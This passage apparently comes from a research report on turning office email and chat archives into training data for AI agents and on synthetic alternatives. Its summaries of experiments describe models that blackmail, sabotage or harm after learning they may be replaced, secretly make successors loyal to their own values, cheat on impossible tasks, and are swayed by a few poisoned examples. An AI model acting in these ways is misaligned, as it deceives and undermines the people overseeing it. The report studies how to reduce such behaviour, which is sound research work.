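Even in a cleaned archive, most messages would teach an agent nothing about friction. A collector has to rebuild the threads, remove duplicates, find friction, judge how people responded to it, check the outcome, balance the set and convert it into a training format. Doing the steps in this order keeps the cost down, because simple programs can handle the first two and the later ones need a large model or a person.

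### Rebuilding threads and removing duplicates

Most email programs use header fields to record which message a reply answers, and software should use those fields where they survive. Otherwise, it can compare the messages' text, participants and sending times, as *A Method to Discover Digital Collaborative Conversations in Business Collaborations* (2019) describes. For *EmailSum* (2021), Zhang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues needed such a method for the Avocado and W3C mail. Their program removed "Re:" and "Fwd:" from the subject lines, grouped messages with the same subject, sorted them by time and deleted copies with the same sender and time. It ended a thread at the first message whose sender and recipients were all new to the thread.

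Zhang and colleagues then kept only threads of three to ten messages in which every message had more than five and fewer than 200 words. That left 8,116 threads from Avocado and 3,478 from W3C. If the W3C threads average 4.5 messages, as the summarised Avocado threads did, the filter kept only about 8% of the W3C messages. The limits suited a study of summaries, but a collector should drop the minimum word count. It would remove the whole kernel thread described earlier, because Pavel's "Applied, thanks" has only two words.

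Some messages belong together without being replies. *Searching Personal Collections* (2024) gives the example of a shop that confirms an order, announces the shipment and reports the delivery in three separate emails. Software can look for such messages, and for notes like Dana's to Helen, by searching messages from the following days for the same people and an unusual term, such as an invoice number.

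Chat rooms are harder to divide into episodes because several conversations run at once. *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (2018) compared the Ubuntu conversations that Lowe and colleagues extracted with conversations that people had separated by hand. Only 10.8% of the extracted conversations matched. Another 67% were missing messages, and these lacked more than half of the conversation on average. An extract that stops early may include a refusal but omit the solution that followed.

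Email archives contain many duplicates because a message to five colleagues sits in six mailboxes. *CEREC* (2021) found 9,724 threads of four or more messages in the Enron mail, but some were copies from other users' folders or parts of longer threads. A collector should keep the longest version of each thread, then remove quoted replies and legal disclaimers. Collectors who use an already cleaned dataset should first check what it leaves out. *This Email Could Save Your Life* (2019) removed boilerplate from the Enron mail but kept only the first message of each thread because it studied subject lines.

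### Finding rare episodes

Reading every thread would take too long, so the collector needs a classifier, a program that sorts threads into categories. Two people first code a sample by hand with the coding sheet. If 2% of threads contain friction and a good response, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 that qualify. Coders can find more by searching for phrases like "any luck with" and for gaps of several days between messages. They should keep the random sample separate for testing, because episodes found by phrase search are probably the easiest to classify.

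A large model can classify episodes if it receives the coding sheet as instructions, and a small model can learn from the coded examples. Written definitions helped in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), where a model's combined score for precision and recall in marking disease mentions rose from 0.36 to 0.58 when it received the guidelines written for human coders. The model still confused overlapping categories, so a classifier will probably also confuse similar labels, such as refusal and missing access.

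The table shows an invented test on 10,000 threads, of which 200 qualify.

| | Qualifies | Does not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 180 of the 200 qualifying threads, a recall of 90%. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 unsuitable ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. Only 180 of the 670 flagged threads qualify, so its precision is about 27%. Nearly three quarters of the selected set would be wrong, even though the classifier is right about most threads of either kind. The general formula shows that rarity is the cause:

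precision = q × r / (q × r + (1 − q) × f)

Here q is the share of threads that qualify, r is the recall and f is the false alarm rate. The same classifier would have 95% precision on a test set in which half the threads qualify, so a developer who tests only on such a set will misjudge its precision on the archive.

A second pass over the 670 flagged threads removes most of the errors. If it has the same recall and false alarm rate as the first pass, and the two make unrelated mistakes, it would keep 162 good threads and about 25 bad ones, for a precision of 87%. But the threads that the first pass wrongly flagged are probably harder than average to classify, and if the second pass wrongly keeps a fifth of them, precision is only 62%. It is therefore better to use a different model or human readers for the second pass.

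*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review on software testing, divided the work in this way. Claude Opus 4.8 was told to keep any paper it was unsure about, and it narrowed 2,245 papers to 178. Two people then checked the papers it kept and a sample of those it rejected, without seeing its decisions. The model missed only one paper that they wanted, a recall of 99.1%.

Office threads will probably be harder to sort than papers with abstracts. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a model that screened online posts for relevance had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78 on 50 posts. According to the paper, these posts were not a random sample, so they don't establish the recall on the full collection. Measuring recall takes a lot of reading when good episodes are rare. In the invented test, the 9,330 rejected threads include 20 good ones, so a coder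 who read 500 of them would find about one.

### Judging the response and the outcome

In the second pass, a model can fill in the coding sheet with a quotation for each entry, and a program can confirm that each quotation appears in the thread. People should check the model by coding a sample without seeing its labels. In a later stage of *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, the coders saw the model's labels before making their own decisions, which probably raised their agreement with it.

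Whoever judges the response also has to consider what it suggests about the person. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, propose asking what sort of character would respond this way, because training makes the model more like that character. In their example, a model asked about its confidential instructions can honestly answer "I can't say" or lie by answering "I don't know". Training on the lie could make the model more willing to lie elsewhere. Similarly, an exchange in which a clerk avoids an awkward request by falsely blaming the computer belongs among the bad examples, even if it ends peacefully.

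Selecting episodes with a specific question works better than selecting them with a general quality score. Kutasov and colleagues had a judge model select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a temptation. Training on them reduced misbehaviour in the honeypot tests only from 22% to 15%, which is one sign that the reasons in an example matter more than the action. Selecting transcripts with the model that normally scores responses by human preference worked even less well.

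The next step is to check how each episode ended. The collector can mark an ending as verified if a tracker, attachment or log confirms it, as stated if the only evidence is a message such as "done", and as unknown if there is no evidence. A correct refusal can also be a verified ending.

The collector then balances the set so that a few people or habits don't dominate it. One manager might supply thousands of approvals, so it helps to limit the number of episodes from any one person. The collector should also count how many episodes have each kind of friction and each ending, and add smooth exchanges, starting at about one in five episodes. The collector should keep some departments or projects out of the training set entirely and save them for later tests.

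### Four training formats

The simplest option is to keep the supplier-file thread as a document and use it in midtraining. The model learns to predict every message, including Ravi's refusal and his late apology, so it learns how people on both sides of an office exchange behave. This option needs the least rewriting and keeps details that nobody thought to label.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared training on documents with training on questions and answers, using about 2,500 machine-written examples of each. On a test of compassion for animals, a small model scored 76.8% after training on the documents and 40.4% after training on the questions and answers. However, the documents gave the model much more text to learn from (5.12 million tokens, against 0.19 million). The difference in scores almost disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated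 examples.

An ordinary document also contains no sign that its lesson applies to an AI. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to add one. A model writes a short reflection, in the assistant's voice, on each document, and the developers insert it into the text after a special marker. For Ravi's refusal, the reflection might be, "He gave a reason and a date, so I would start on something else."

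For supervised fine-tuning, the collector can recast Dana as the assistant. The model sees Helen's instruction and whatever Dana had read so far, and learns to write Dana's next message. It is trained to predict only the assistant's words, so it sees Ravi's missed deadline as context but doesn't learn to imitate it. This format is closest to how people use an assistant. But the thread starts after Helen gave her instruction, so the collector has to invent it. The collector also has to remove remarks that make sense only from a human, such as "I'll do it after lunch". And the format can't represent one of Dana's best decisions, sending nothing between Monday and Wednesday.

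Adding tool calls makes that decision visible. The agent sends the request, reads the answer, opens the contracts and sets a reminder for Wednesday afternoon. When the reminder comes and there is no file, it writes again, and on Thursday it tells Helen about the new time. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) describes how to prepare such sequences from simulated offices. A program checks the outcome and structure of each sequence, converts it to the training format and, where necessary, marks the parts the model should learn from. An email archive contains only the messages, so somebody has to invent the reminder and the opening of the contracts. Issue trackers are a better source for this format because their logs record some of the actual steps.

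In the fourth format, the developer rebuilds Dana's situation as it stood on Monday morning, lets an agent work through it and rewards good conduct, without using Dana's own conduct as an example. *WorkBorne* (2026) builds tasks from real work files by either copying each file, removing finished answers from it or leaving it out. In Dana's case, the developer would keep the contracts, hide the finished price comparison and Ravi's later messages, and have a simulated Ravi answer the agent. *WorkGenesis* (2026) similarly turns underused work records into tasks with written acceptance criteria.

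This produces more training material from the same archive. According to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), *WorkBorne* produced 7,882 tasks from 1,061 collections of files. The agent can also try responses that nobody in the archive tried, and learn from the score. Conduct is difficult to score, because a check on the finished comparison wouldn't show whether the agent pestered Ravi to get it. Some projects use even less of the original text. The mailbox in *Agent-World* (2026) contains 2,000 synthetic emails, and the project uses a large file of Enron mail as a source of statistics.

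A collector with a few thousand checked episodes should probably start by recasting them and adding tool calls. Public project threads, which are plentiful, make more sense as documents.

### Whether an AI learns from human colleagues

The document format helps only if reading about human colleagues changes how the model behaves as an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe the model after pretraining as having many possible characters for the assistant, with each later training example making some more likely and others less. Their account doesn't settle whether patient humans or fictional AIs have more influence. The assistant learns early in post-training that it is an AI, which should make it draw on the AIs in its training text. But Anthropic also cites research on models' internal activity that places the assistant close to helpful human professionals.

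*Story Imprinting* (2026) is the most direct test so far. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on short machine-written stories about humans, then tested the models in ordinary conversations. In one set of 6,000 stories, 100 showed a helper who gave good advice until somebody insulted them, then gave subtly harmful advice. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When all the training stories were harmless, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. The assistant had adopted a human character's behaviour, although the stories contained no AI and did not resemble chats.

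The assistant learned more from characters who resembled it. In another experiment, a helpful character started talking about bees when told not to do something, while a dismissive character talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was much smaller when both characters were polite, at roughly 30% for one who gave help and 20% for one who asked for it.

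That last result matters for office records because the person who runs into friction is often the one making a request. Dana asks Ravi for help, but she is also doing a job for Helen. Including Helen's instruction would make Dana look more like an assistant and might make the example more effective.

The assistant picked up attitudes as well as actions. In some stories, a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets but showed reluctance through body language. After training on these, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories. So an employee who does a task properly but complains about it to a friend may be a worse example than the coding sheet suggests.

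In preliminary tests for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents linking compassion to AI assistants made their small model noticeably more compassionate than documents that recommended compassion without mentioning AI. Both results could be right, since the stories showed characters acting, while the documents made claims about what AI systems are like. Such claims can have a large effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9% by adding documents about well-behaved AIs to its early training. They varied text about AIs, so their experiment doesn't show what human examples would do.

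An archive without any AI in it can therefore probably influence an AI's conduct, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The stories were artificial, and each set repeated one pattern many times. When the researchers mixed stories into general text and trained a base model on the mix, the transfer was substantially weaker. Real office mail is less uniform than the stories, so its effect could be weaker still. Linking the records to an AI, by recasting a participant as one or adding reflections, is a sensible precaution.

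### How much text an archive yields

A rough estimate shows which formats an archive can supply:

messages needed = tokens wanted / (tokens per message × share of messages kept)

The table is illustrative and assumes that an email has 50 words, as in Zhang and colleagues' threads, or about 67 tokens, and that a chat message has 15 words, or 20 tokens. The 2% rate assumes that the collector finds and keeps every qualifying thread. The 0.5% rate is roughly what remains if two passes find 81% of those threads and a third of the threads found have a verified ending.

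| Tokens wanted | Emails, 2% kept | Emails, 0.5% kept | Chat messages, 2% kept | Chat messages, 0.5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 2.25 million | 9 million | 7.5 million | 30 million |
| 30 million | 22.5 million | 90 million | 75 million | 300 million |
| 500 million | 375 million | 1.5 billion | 1.25 billion | 5 billion |

The two smaller targets match the sizes of datasets Kutasov and colleagues used. The largest would be 1% of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage. After deduplication, Enron's roughly 200,000 messages would yield at most about 270,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the smallest target. Spirit Airlines' 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages would yield between 83 million and 333 million tokens, which is still too few for the largest target.

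Converting episodes into training transcripts could greatly reduce the number of emails needed. Kutasov and colleagues' 10,000 transcripts contained about 30 million tokens, or 3,000 each, while an episode of six emails contains about 400. If instructions, tool calls and tool outputs expanded each episode to 3,000 tokens, 30 million tokens would take 60,000 selected emails instead of 450,000. But most of that text would be generated rather than taken from the emails, so a token count alone can greatly overstate how much human conduct a set contains. Collectors should report the number of episodes as well.

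### How selection goes wrong

A training set full of episodes in which people accept refusals gracefully may teach an agent to accept everything. Signs of this include never asking for a reason and making a payment because a manager promises to arrange the second signature later. Developers can test for this with cases in which a good colleague would object. If the agent gives in, the set needs more episodes in which somebody politely disagreed with a senior person.

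A model can also learn to put work off. Willison reports in *Fine-tuning GPT3.5-turbo based on 140k slack messages* that Ross Lazerowitz trained a model on his own workplace chat and asked it for a 500-word blog post. It replied, "Sure, I shall work on that in the morning". A colleague who writes that will usually do the work the next day, but the model had learned only to write the message. The signs of this problem are promises with no action after them and mentions of lunch or weekends. Collectors should keep episodes in which someone waits for another person, and remove those in which the person recast as the assistant simply postpones a task.

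Terse replies are a related problem. Modal's *DoppelBot*, a guide to building a program that imitates a Slack user, solved it by setting a minimum length for the user's messages. That would remove replies like "Yes, Wednesday", which a collection of routine cooperation should keep. It would be better to add instructions that show when a short answer is enough.

Mail from a failed firm may contain the practices that helped to ruin it. A model that learns them might behave well in ordinary tests and badly under pressure, just as the assistant in *Story Imprinting* gave harmful advice only after an insult. The harmful stories made up 1.7% of that training set, equivalent to 85 episodes in a set of 5,000. Scattered mistakes would probably do less damage than those stories, which all showed the same pattern, but people in one company tend to share habits, so their mistakes may follow a pattern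 too. To check for this, developers can train one model with the firm's mail and another without it, then compare them in scenes with a quarterly deadline or an auditor's question.

Strict filters can remove the refusals that the collector set out to find. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), which describes a model for personal devices, discarded synthetic examples in which the agent failed to complete its goals. That makes sense for teaching skills, but the same filter would delete an episode in which a clerk correctly explains that a refund is impossible. If refusals make up 12% of the hand-coded sample but only 2% of the finished set, a filter has probably removed most of them. *Work Agents* recommends reporting how many attempts, accepted tasks and usable action sequences a project produces. Collectors could also report how many episodes with each kind of ending remain after every step, to see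 which filter to relax.

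## Synthetic alternatives: stories, documents and simulated workplaces

Having a language model write episodes would be easier than collecting real ones, which may require buying, cleaning and sorting an entire archive to get a few thousand usable episodes. Machine-written episodes need no seller's permission, describe no real employees and can show whatever behaviour a developer asks for. Developers already use synthetic text to change how their models behave, and nearly all measurements of such training come from synthetic text rather than real records. Some of this material is documents and stories used as training text, and some comes from simulated workplaces where the model is trained by doing tasks.

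### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Synthetic document training means training a model on machine-written articles, stories or reports that describe the behaviour a developer wants. The most controlled test of it is *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which discarded about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AIs choosing harmful actions in one model's training data and good actions in the other's.

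The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would help an AI that wanted power, resources or its own survival. In one example, an AI designs its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

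For 2,671 of the questions, other models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, in forms such as news reports, lecture transcripts and film summaries, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The remaining 1,503 questions came from the textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows the result after post-training on the questions with matching documents, with no description of the assistant in the prompt.

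| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing the existing discussion of AI. The held-out result also rules out simple memorisation of the answers, though the textbook questions involve the same sort of dilemma. Post-training, which included more than two million example conversations, reduced but did not remove the advantage.

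In the third row, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, which is a reason not to assume that models simply copy the behaviour in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

They also tried adding the good documents late in training. This matters to a collector because it works with an existing model, and training one from scratch cost them roughly $35,000. Misaligned choices on the matched questions fell to 6% when 500 million tokens of documents appeared only in midtraining, and to 1% when the same amount appeared in a short extra stage after midtraining. But after post-training, the rates rose to 24% and 15%. Spreading ten times as many documents over the whole of training gave 13%. Even 500 million tokens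 is more than the Spirit Airlines archive would yield on the earlier estimates.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, by contrast, suggests that it helps to start early. It compared adding an assistant's reflections throughout pretraining with adding them only at the end. Adding them throughout made models follow a written set of values more closely and make fewer risky choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Adding them only at the end did little for either, but it was enough to help models resist prompts designed to get round their safety training. On the risky choices, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one. The two projects used different texts, tests and post-training, so the best time to add such material is still unclear.

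The average score on seven ability benchmarks fell modestly, from 0.49 to 0.45 when the documents appeared throughout training and to 0.47 when they appeared late. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the drop may be chance.

The test was very different from office work. A model that picks the better of two written options might still act differently after working through forty messages in a mailbox, and these models were too weak to test as agents. The post-training included no reinforcement learning. The documents barely changed scores for traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness on a standard personality questionnaire, which suggests a fairly narrow effect.

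### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model, on 230,000 of these documents, or about 340 million tokens. The researchers trained one version on documents about well-behaved AIs and another on documents about misaligned AIs, while a third skipped this stage. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems, without any safety training.

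On the original two-choice questions, the versions still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most of the chat tests, the versions trained on the two kinds of documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On tests of agents, such as programming tasks that were impossible to pass without cheating, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

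OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made alignment questions more prominent to the model. If so, the benefit came more from the documents' topic than from the good example. That would make stories about patient AIs less likely to make agents patient. The effect also faded as the tests became less similar to the documents, and waiting for a supplier file is less like a story about an AI's successor than most of these tests were.

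### Actions with and without reasons

Anthropic's experiments had more success, mainly when the training text contained good reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant resisted a temptation helped only a little. They then kept the same kind of scene but changed the assistant's responses by giving the model extra instructions while generating them, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to argue against a bad rule but leave the final decision to humans. They deleted these instructions before training.

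The assistant resists the temptation in both sets of responses. In one of the plain responses, it lists its goals and says it will not commit sabotage. In one written with the extra instructions, it also explains that changing the performance data would falsify a record, says openly that the measure is unfair, and plans to raise this through the proper channels.

In the most efficient training set, users asked for advice about their own dilemmas, and the AI itself faced no temptations. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to recommend a figure for how much disruption to allow, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and it explains what they should find out before deciding.

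| Training set | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypot evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and shows its reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice without the final rewriting step | Not given | 19% |

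The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour, so it had learned more than how to pass the honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results support this, but not quite cleanly, because the extra instructions also made the assistant more honest and more deferential. The presence of reasons alone also doesn't easily explain the last row of the table. Those responses were advice too, written with some encouragement to follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. They lacked only a final revision by Claude to fit the constitution better, so mediocre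 reasons may help little more than no reasons at all.

In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the model had seen no examples of how to behave in the blackmail scene. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI had instead used reinforcement learning on technical problems, which may partly explain why the two companies' results disagree.

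### Explaining a rule before showing examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) studies how documents and examples work together in training. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. The method trains a model first on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec, and then on example conversations.

In a demonstration of the method, two copies of a small model read documents that gave different reasons for preferring the same cheeses. The first copy read that the cheeses were affordable, and the second that they were American. Both then trained on identical conversations containing statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

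Office records are just as ambiguous. Dana may have waited for the supplier file out of respect for the suppliers' bank details, fear of Ravi or indifference to the job. A model that learned indifference would behave well in this thread but badly elsewhere. Documents that explain why colleagues respect one another's deadlines might help it learn respect instead.

The method also worked on a more serious test, where an email agent has a chance to do harm after discovering that the company may replace it. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. With the documents, Li and colleagues needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as many example conversations for comparable results, which would suit a collector with only a few thousand good episodes. For one model,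 however, a very large set of examples with reasoning eventually did as well.

They also compared specs with different amounts of explanation. With a bare list of rules, one model misread its own rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules lowered it to 2%.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found the method much more fragile. Its models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. The charter requires each voyage to go to a qualified crew that has had little work that year, while a profit-seeking dispatcher picks the cheapest crew. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit-seeking led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed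 the charter 90% of the time.

Then they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher ignored the charter and took the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. In a set of 5,000 episodes, 2% is 100, and the two-pass selection described earlier would leave more unsuitable episodes than that. Most would be irrelevant rather than harmful, but this result gives a collector good reason to search the final set specifically for shortcuts that worked.

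Another experiment by Baines and colleagues supports using real records. They left two of the charter's rules out of the examples, so the model learned them only from documents. The documents raised adherence to these rules from 19% to 53% in their largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank further when the documents described the rules without showing anyone apply them, so explanations apparently need to be accompanied by examples. They ran most of these tests once and relied mainly on one simple setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

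### Does the evidence apply to uneventful records?

Records of routine work mostly show actions without reasons. "Wednesday is fine" does not show why Dana accepts the delay, and her two days of silence give even less information. Anthropic's results are evidence against training on such records unmodified. The small gain from 30 million tokens of correct actions is the closest thing to a measurement of the effect of examples without reasons.

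Still, some ordinary messages contain reasons. Ravi explains that the file has bank details, Pavel explains why he rejects a patch, and in the filmed households about three quarters of refusals came with a reason. A collector can favour episodes like these. The honeypots also gave the model a strong incentive to misbehave. Waiting until Wednesday requires less moral reasoning than declining to blackmail someone, so plain examples might be enough to teach it, though no experiment has tested this.

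The synthetic evidence also has a gap, because much of it involves dramatic situations rather than routine work. Every document behind the main results of Tice and colleagues has an AI facing a high-stakes choice. Kutasov and colleagues include in their appendix the prompt for their first set of stories, which gives a model the constitution and then introduces a story from a collection "describing superintelligent AI". The prompt doesn't mention blackmail or sabotage, but nobody would expect it to produce a story about routine office work.

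A later set of about 12,000 stories is more relevant, because many are about ordinary but difficult conversations with users, in which the AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm. When Kutasov and colleagues added these stories to their documents, misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. This is the best sign so far that fairly ordinary material can improve behaviour in a dramatic scene. But the stories narrate what the AI thinks and feels, which an email thread doesn't. They were also part of a larger mixture, so the effect of the ordinary ones alone is unknown.

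In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report that two sets of fiction did far worse than the documents about high-stakes choices, even though one set contained about 880 million tokens. That set consisted of 5,219 out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified by an unusual marker.

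They offer several explanations: stories devote many words to scenery and other characters, the successful documents closely resembled the test questions, and a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a quiet scene to a dangerous one. But all the test questions were about serious misconduct. A story about a loyal companion could fail to stop an AI from seizing power and still teach it to wait for a colleague. The appendix therefore does not show whether quiet stories improve behaviour in quiet situations, which is what someone collecting records of routine cooperation most needs to know.

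Stories can also influence agents without any training. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) put short stories in the prompts of four agents that played a five-round game. In each round, every agent received ten points and could contribute some to a pool. The pool grew by half and was split equally, so each point contributed returned 0.375 points to the agent that gave it (1.5 divided by 4). The group earned the most when everyone contributed everything, but an individual agent earned more in any one round by contributing nothing.

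Agents that all read the same story about teamwork contributed more. When agents received different stories at random, those told to maximise their own reward earned the most. An agent that has learned patience from office records will probably also work with agents trained differently, so its training should include episodes in which a colleague repeatedly takes without giving anything back.

### How developers build a simulated workplace

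A simulated workplace is an artificial company with mailboxes, chats, files and tasks, where an agent practises and receives a score. The industry calls it a reinforcement learning gym. Unlike a document, it can respond to what the agent does.

*CoworkEnv* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from a skill the agent should learn. A language model then writes a request, the records the agent will need, a list of checks for success and a list of forbidden actions. In one task, the agent must find large customers' support requests that have been open for more than 48 hours and email the account manager. The opening times, customer categories and manager's address are in different records. The task also includes a decoy, a request marked as high priority that hasn't been open long enough.

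Programs then test the scoring before any agent uses it. An invented record of a perfect attempt must get full marks, an empty record must get none, and adding a forbidden action must reduce the safety score to zero. If a test fails, the model receives an error report and writes the task again.

*Cowork-Gym* produced 64,888 workspaces in a similar way. It derived some tasks from a list of skills and types of work, and others from existing material such as financial reports and legal documents. One agent built each workspace, another wrote the checks separately, and a third tried to run everything and reported defects.

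Each workspace can also have a simulated user with a private goal and limited knowledge. This user answers questions, corrects drafts and sometimes edits the shared files. It might replace a table of figures after the agent has finished the first analysis, so the agent has to notice the change and redo its work. This could plausibly happen in a real office, and an email archive would record only part of it.

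Other projects script the conversations in advance. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) bases 30 imaginary projects on public papers and reports. A model first plans a sequence of events, such as one person sharing a wrong figure, another noticing it, and the first confirming and correcting it. The system then turns the plan into records, including 4,231 Slack messages, 210 emails and 90 sets of meeting notes. The uncorrected versions stay in the workspace, as they would in a real one.

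Lee and colleagues built this workspace to test whether models can answer questions about it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 68% correctly with 50 records to consult, but only about 55% when the records contradicted one another. The scripted corrections could also serve as examples of how to handle a colleague's error. But they would show a language model's version of how people take correction, and the planner set how often anyone made a mistake.

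### Better at tasks, but better behaved?

Practice in these workplaces makes agents more capable. *Cowork-Gym* trained three models and raised their average scores on six benchmarks by 8.7, 6.4 and 4.1 points. Xie and colleagues used example runs from their simulated workplaces to raise a small model's score on office-style tasks from 46.6 to 64.1. Its score on tasks that involved a conversation with a user rose from 45.9 to 77.8.

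These figures mainly measure whether the agent did the job. In *Cowork-Gym*, a program checks the files, a language model judges their content, and the reward combines the two scores:

reward = s^w × c^(1 − w)

Here s is the program's score, c is the language model's score, and w is the weight given to the program. With equal weights, scores of 1 and 0.25 give a reward of 0.5. If either score is zero, the reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on how often the agent reminded Ravi unless someone writes a check for that.

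Both projects can include such checks. *Cowork-Gym* limits the score of an agent that crosses a "red line". In one safety task by Xie and colleagues, the agent must investigate a suspicious request to change payment details, and it loses its safety score if it uses certain tools for submitting changes or sending messages. But their headline results do not separate conduct from task completion, and they warn that a score reflects only what its checks cover.

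Strict filters can discard correct refusals here too. *Cowork-Gym* began with 77,729 attempts and kept 24,732 before a final selection. It rejected attempts in which the agent falsely claimed success, which helps teach honesty. But it also rejected attempts that ended with an unresolved failure, and these might include correct refusals unless the task's designer had made refusal the right answer. Xie and colleagues note that keeping only successful attempts may discard useful examples of recovery.

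A developer could instead reward conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover, and the improvements persisted when testers put the model under pressure.

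In a simulated workplace, the coding sheet could be used to score the agent. For Dana's task, the agent would lose marks for following up with Ravi before Wednesday afternoon or for looking for the unedited file elsewhere. It would gain marks for telling Helen about the delay before the comparison was due.

### Simulated people are too easy to work with

An agent can learn to handle a difficult colleague in a simulated workplace only if the simulated colleague is difficult in a realistic way. Most studies of this kind of realism compare simulated customers or users with real ones. Colleagues may differ from customers and users, but the same models would usually simulate them.

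*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found simulated customers too wordy and uniformly polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers volunteered everything the agent needed, put up with its mistakes and never expressed real frustration, while people wrote things like "This is ridiculous". Agents completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, so a developer who tested only on simulated customers would overrate the agent.

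*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite than real ones, but they wrote about as many words per turn. They said "please" or "thank you", apologized, or used similar phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and they asked questions about twice as often. The agents were also more polite to simulated users, so training data made from these conversations would contain too much courtesy on both sides. Telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the differences.

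*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real purchase outcomes and found that the simulation failed for people whose willingness to buy was declining. Making every simulated customer slightly ruder would not fix that, so lack of rudeness may not be the main problem. The office equivalent is a colleague who answers the first two requests cheerfully and stops reading after the fifth. If a simulated colleague never runs out of patience, an agent can keep pestering them without consequence, and reinforcement learning may teach it to do so.

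Real people also differ more from one another than simulated ones do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on programming and writing tasks. The simulators missed some real user behaviour and added some that real users don't show. Combining two simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap. A developer could therefore have several models play the colleagues, instead of giving one model several job titles.

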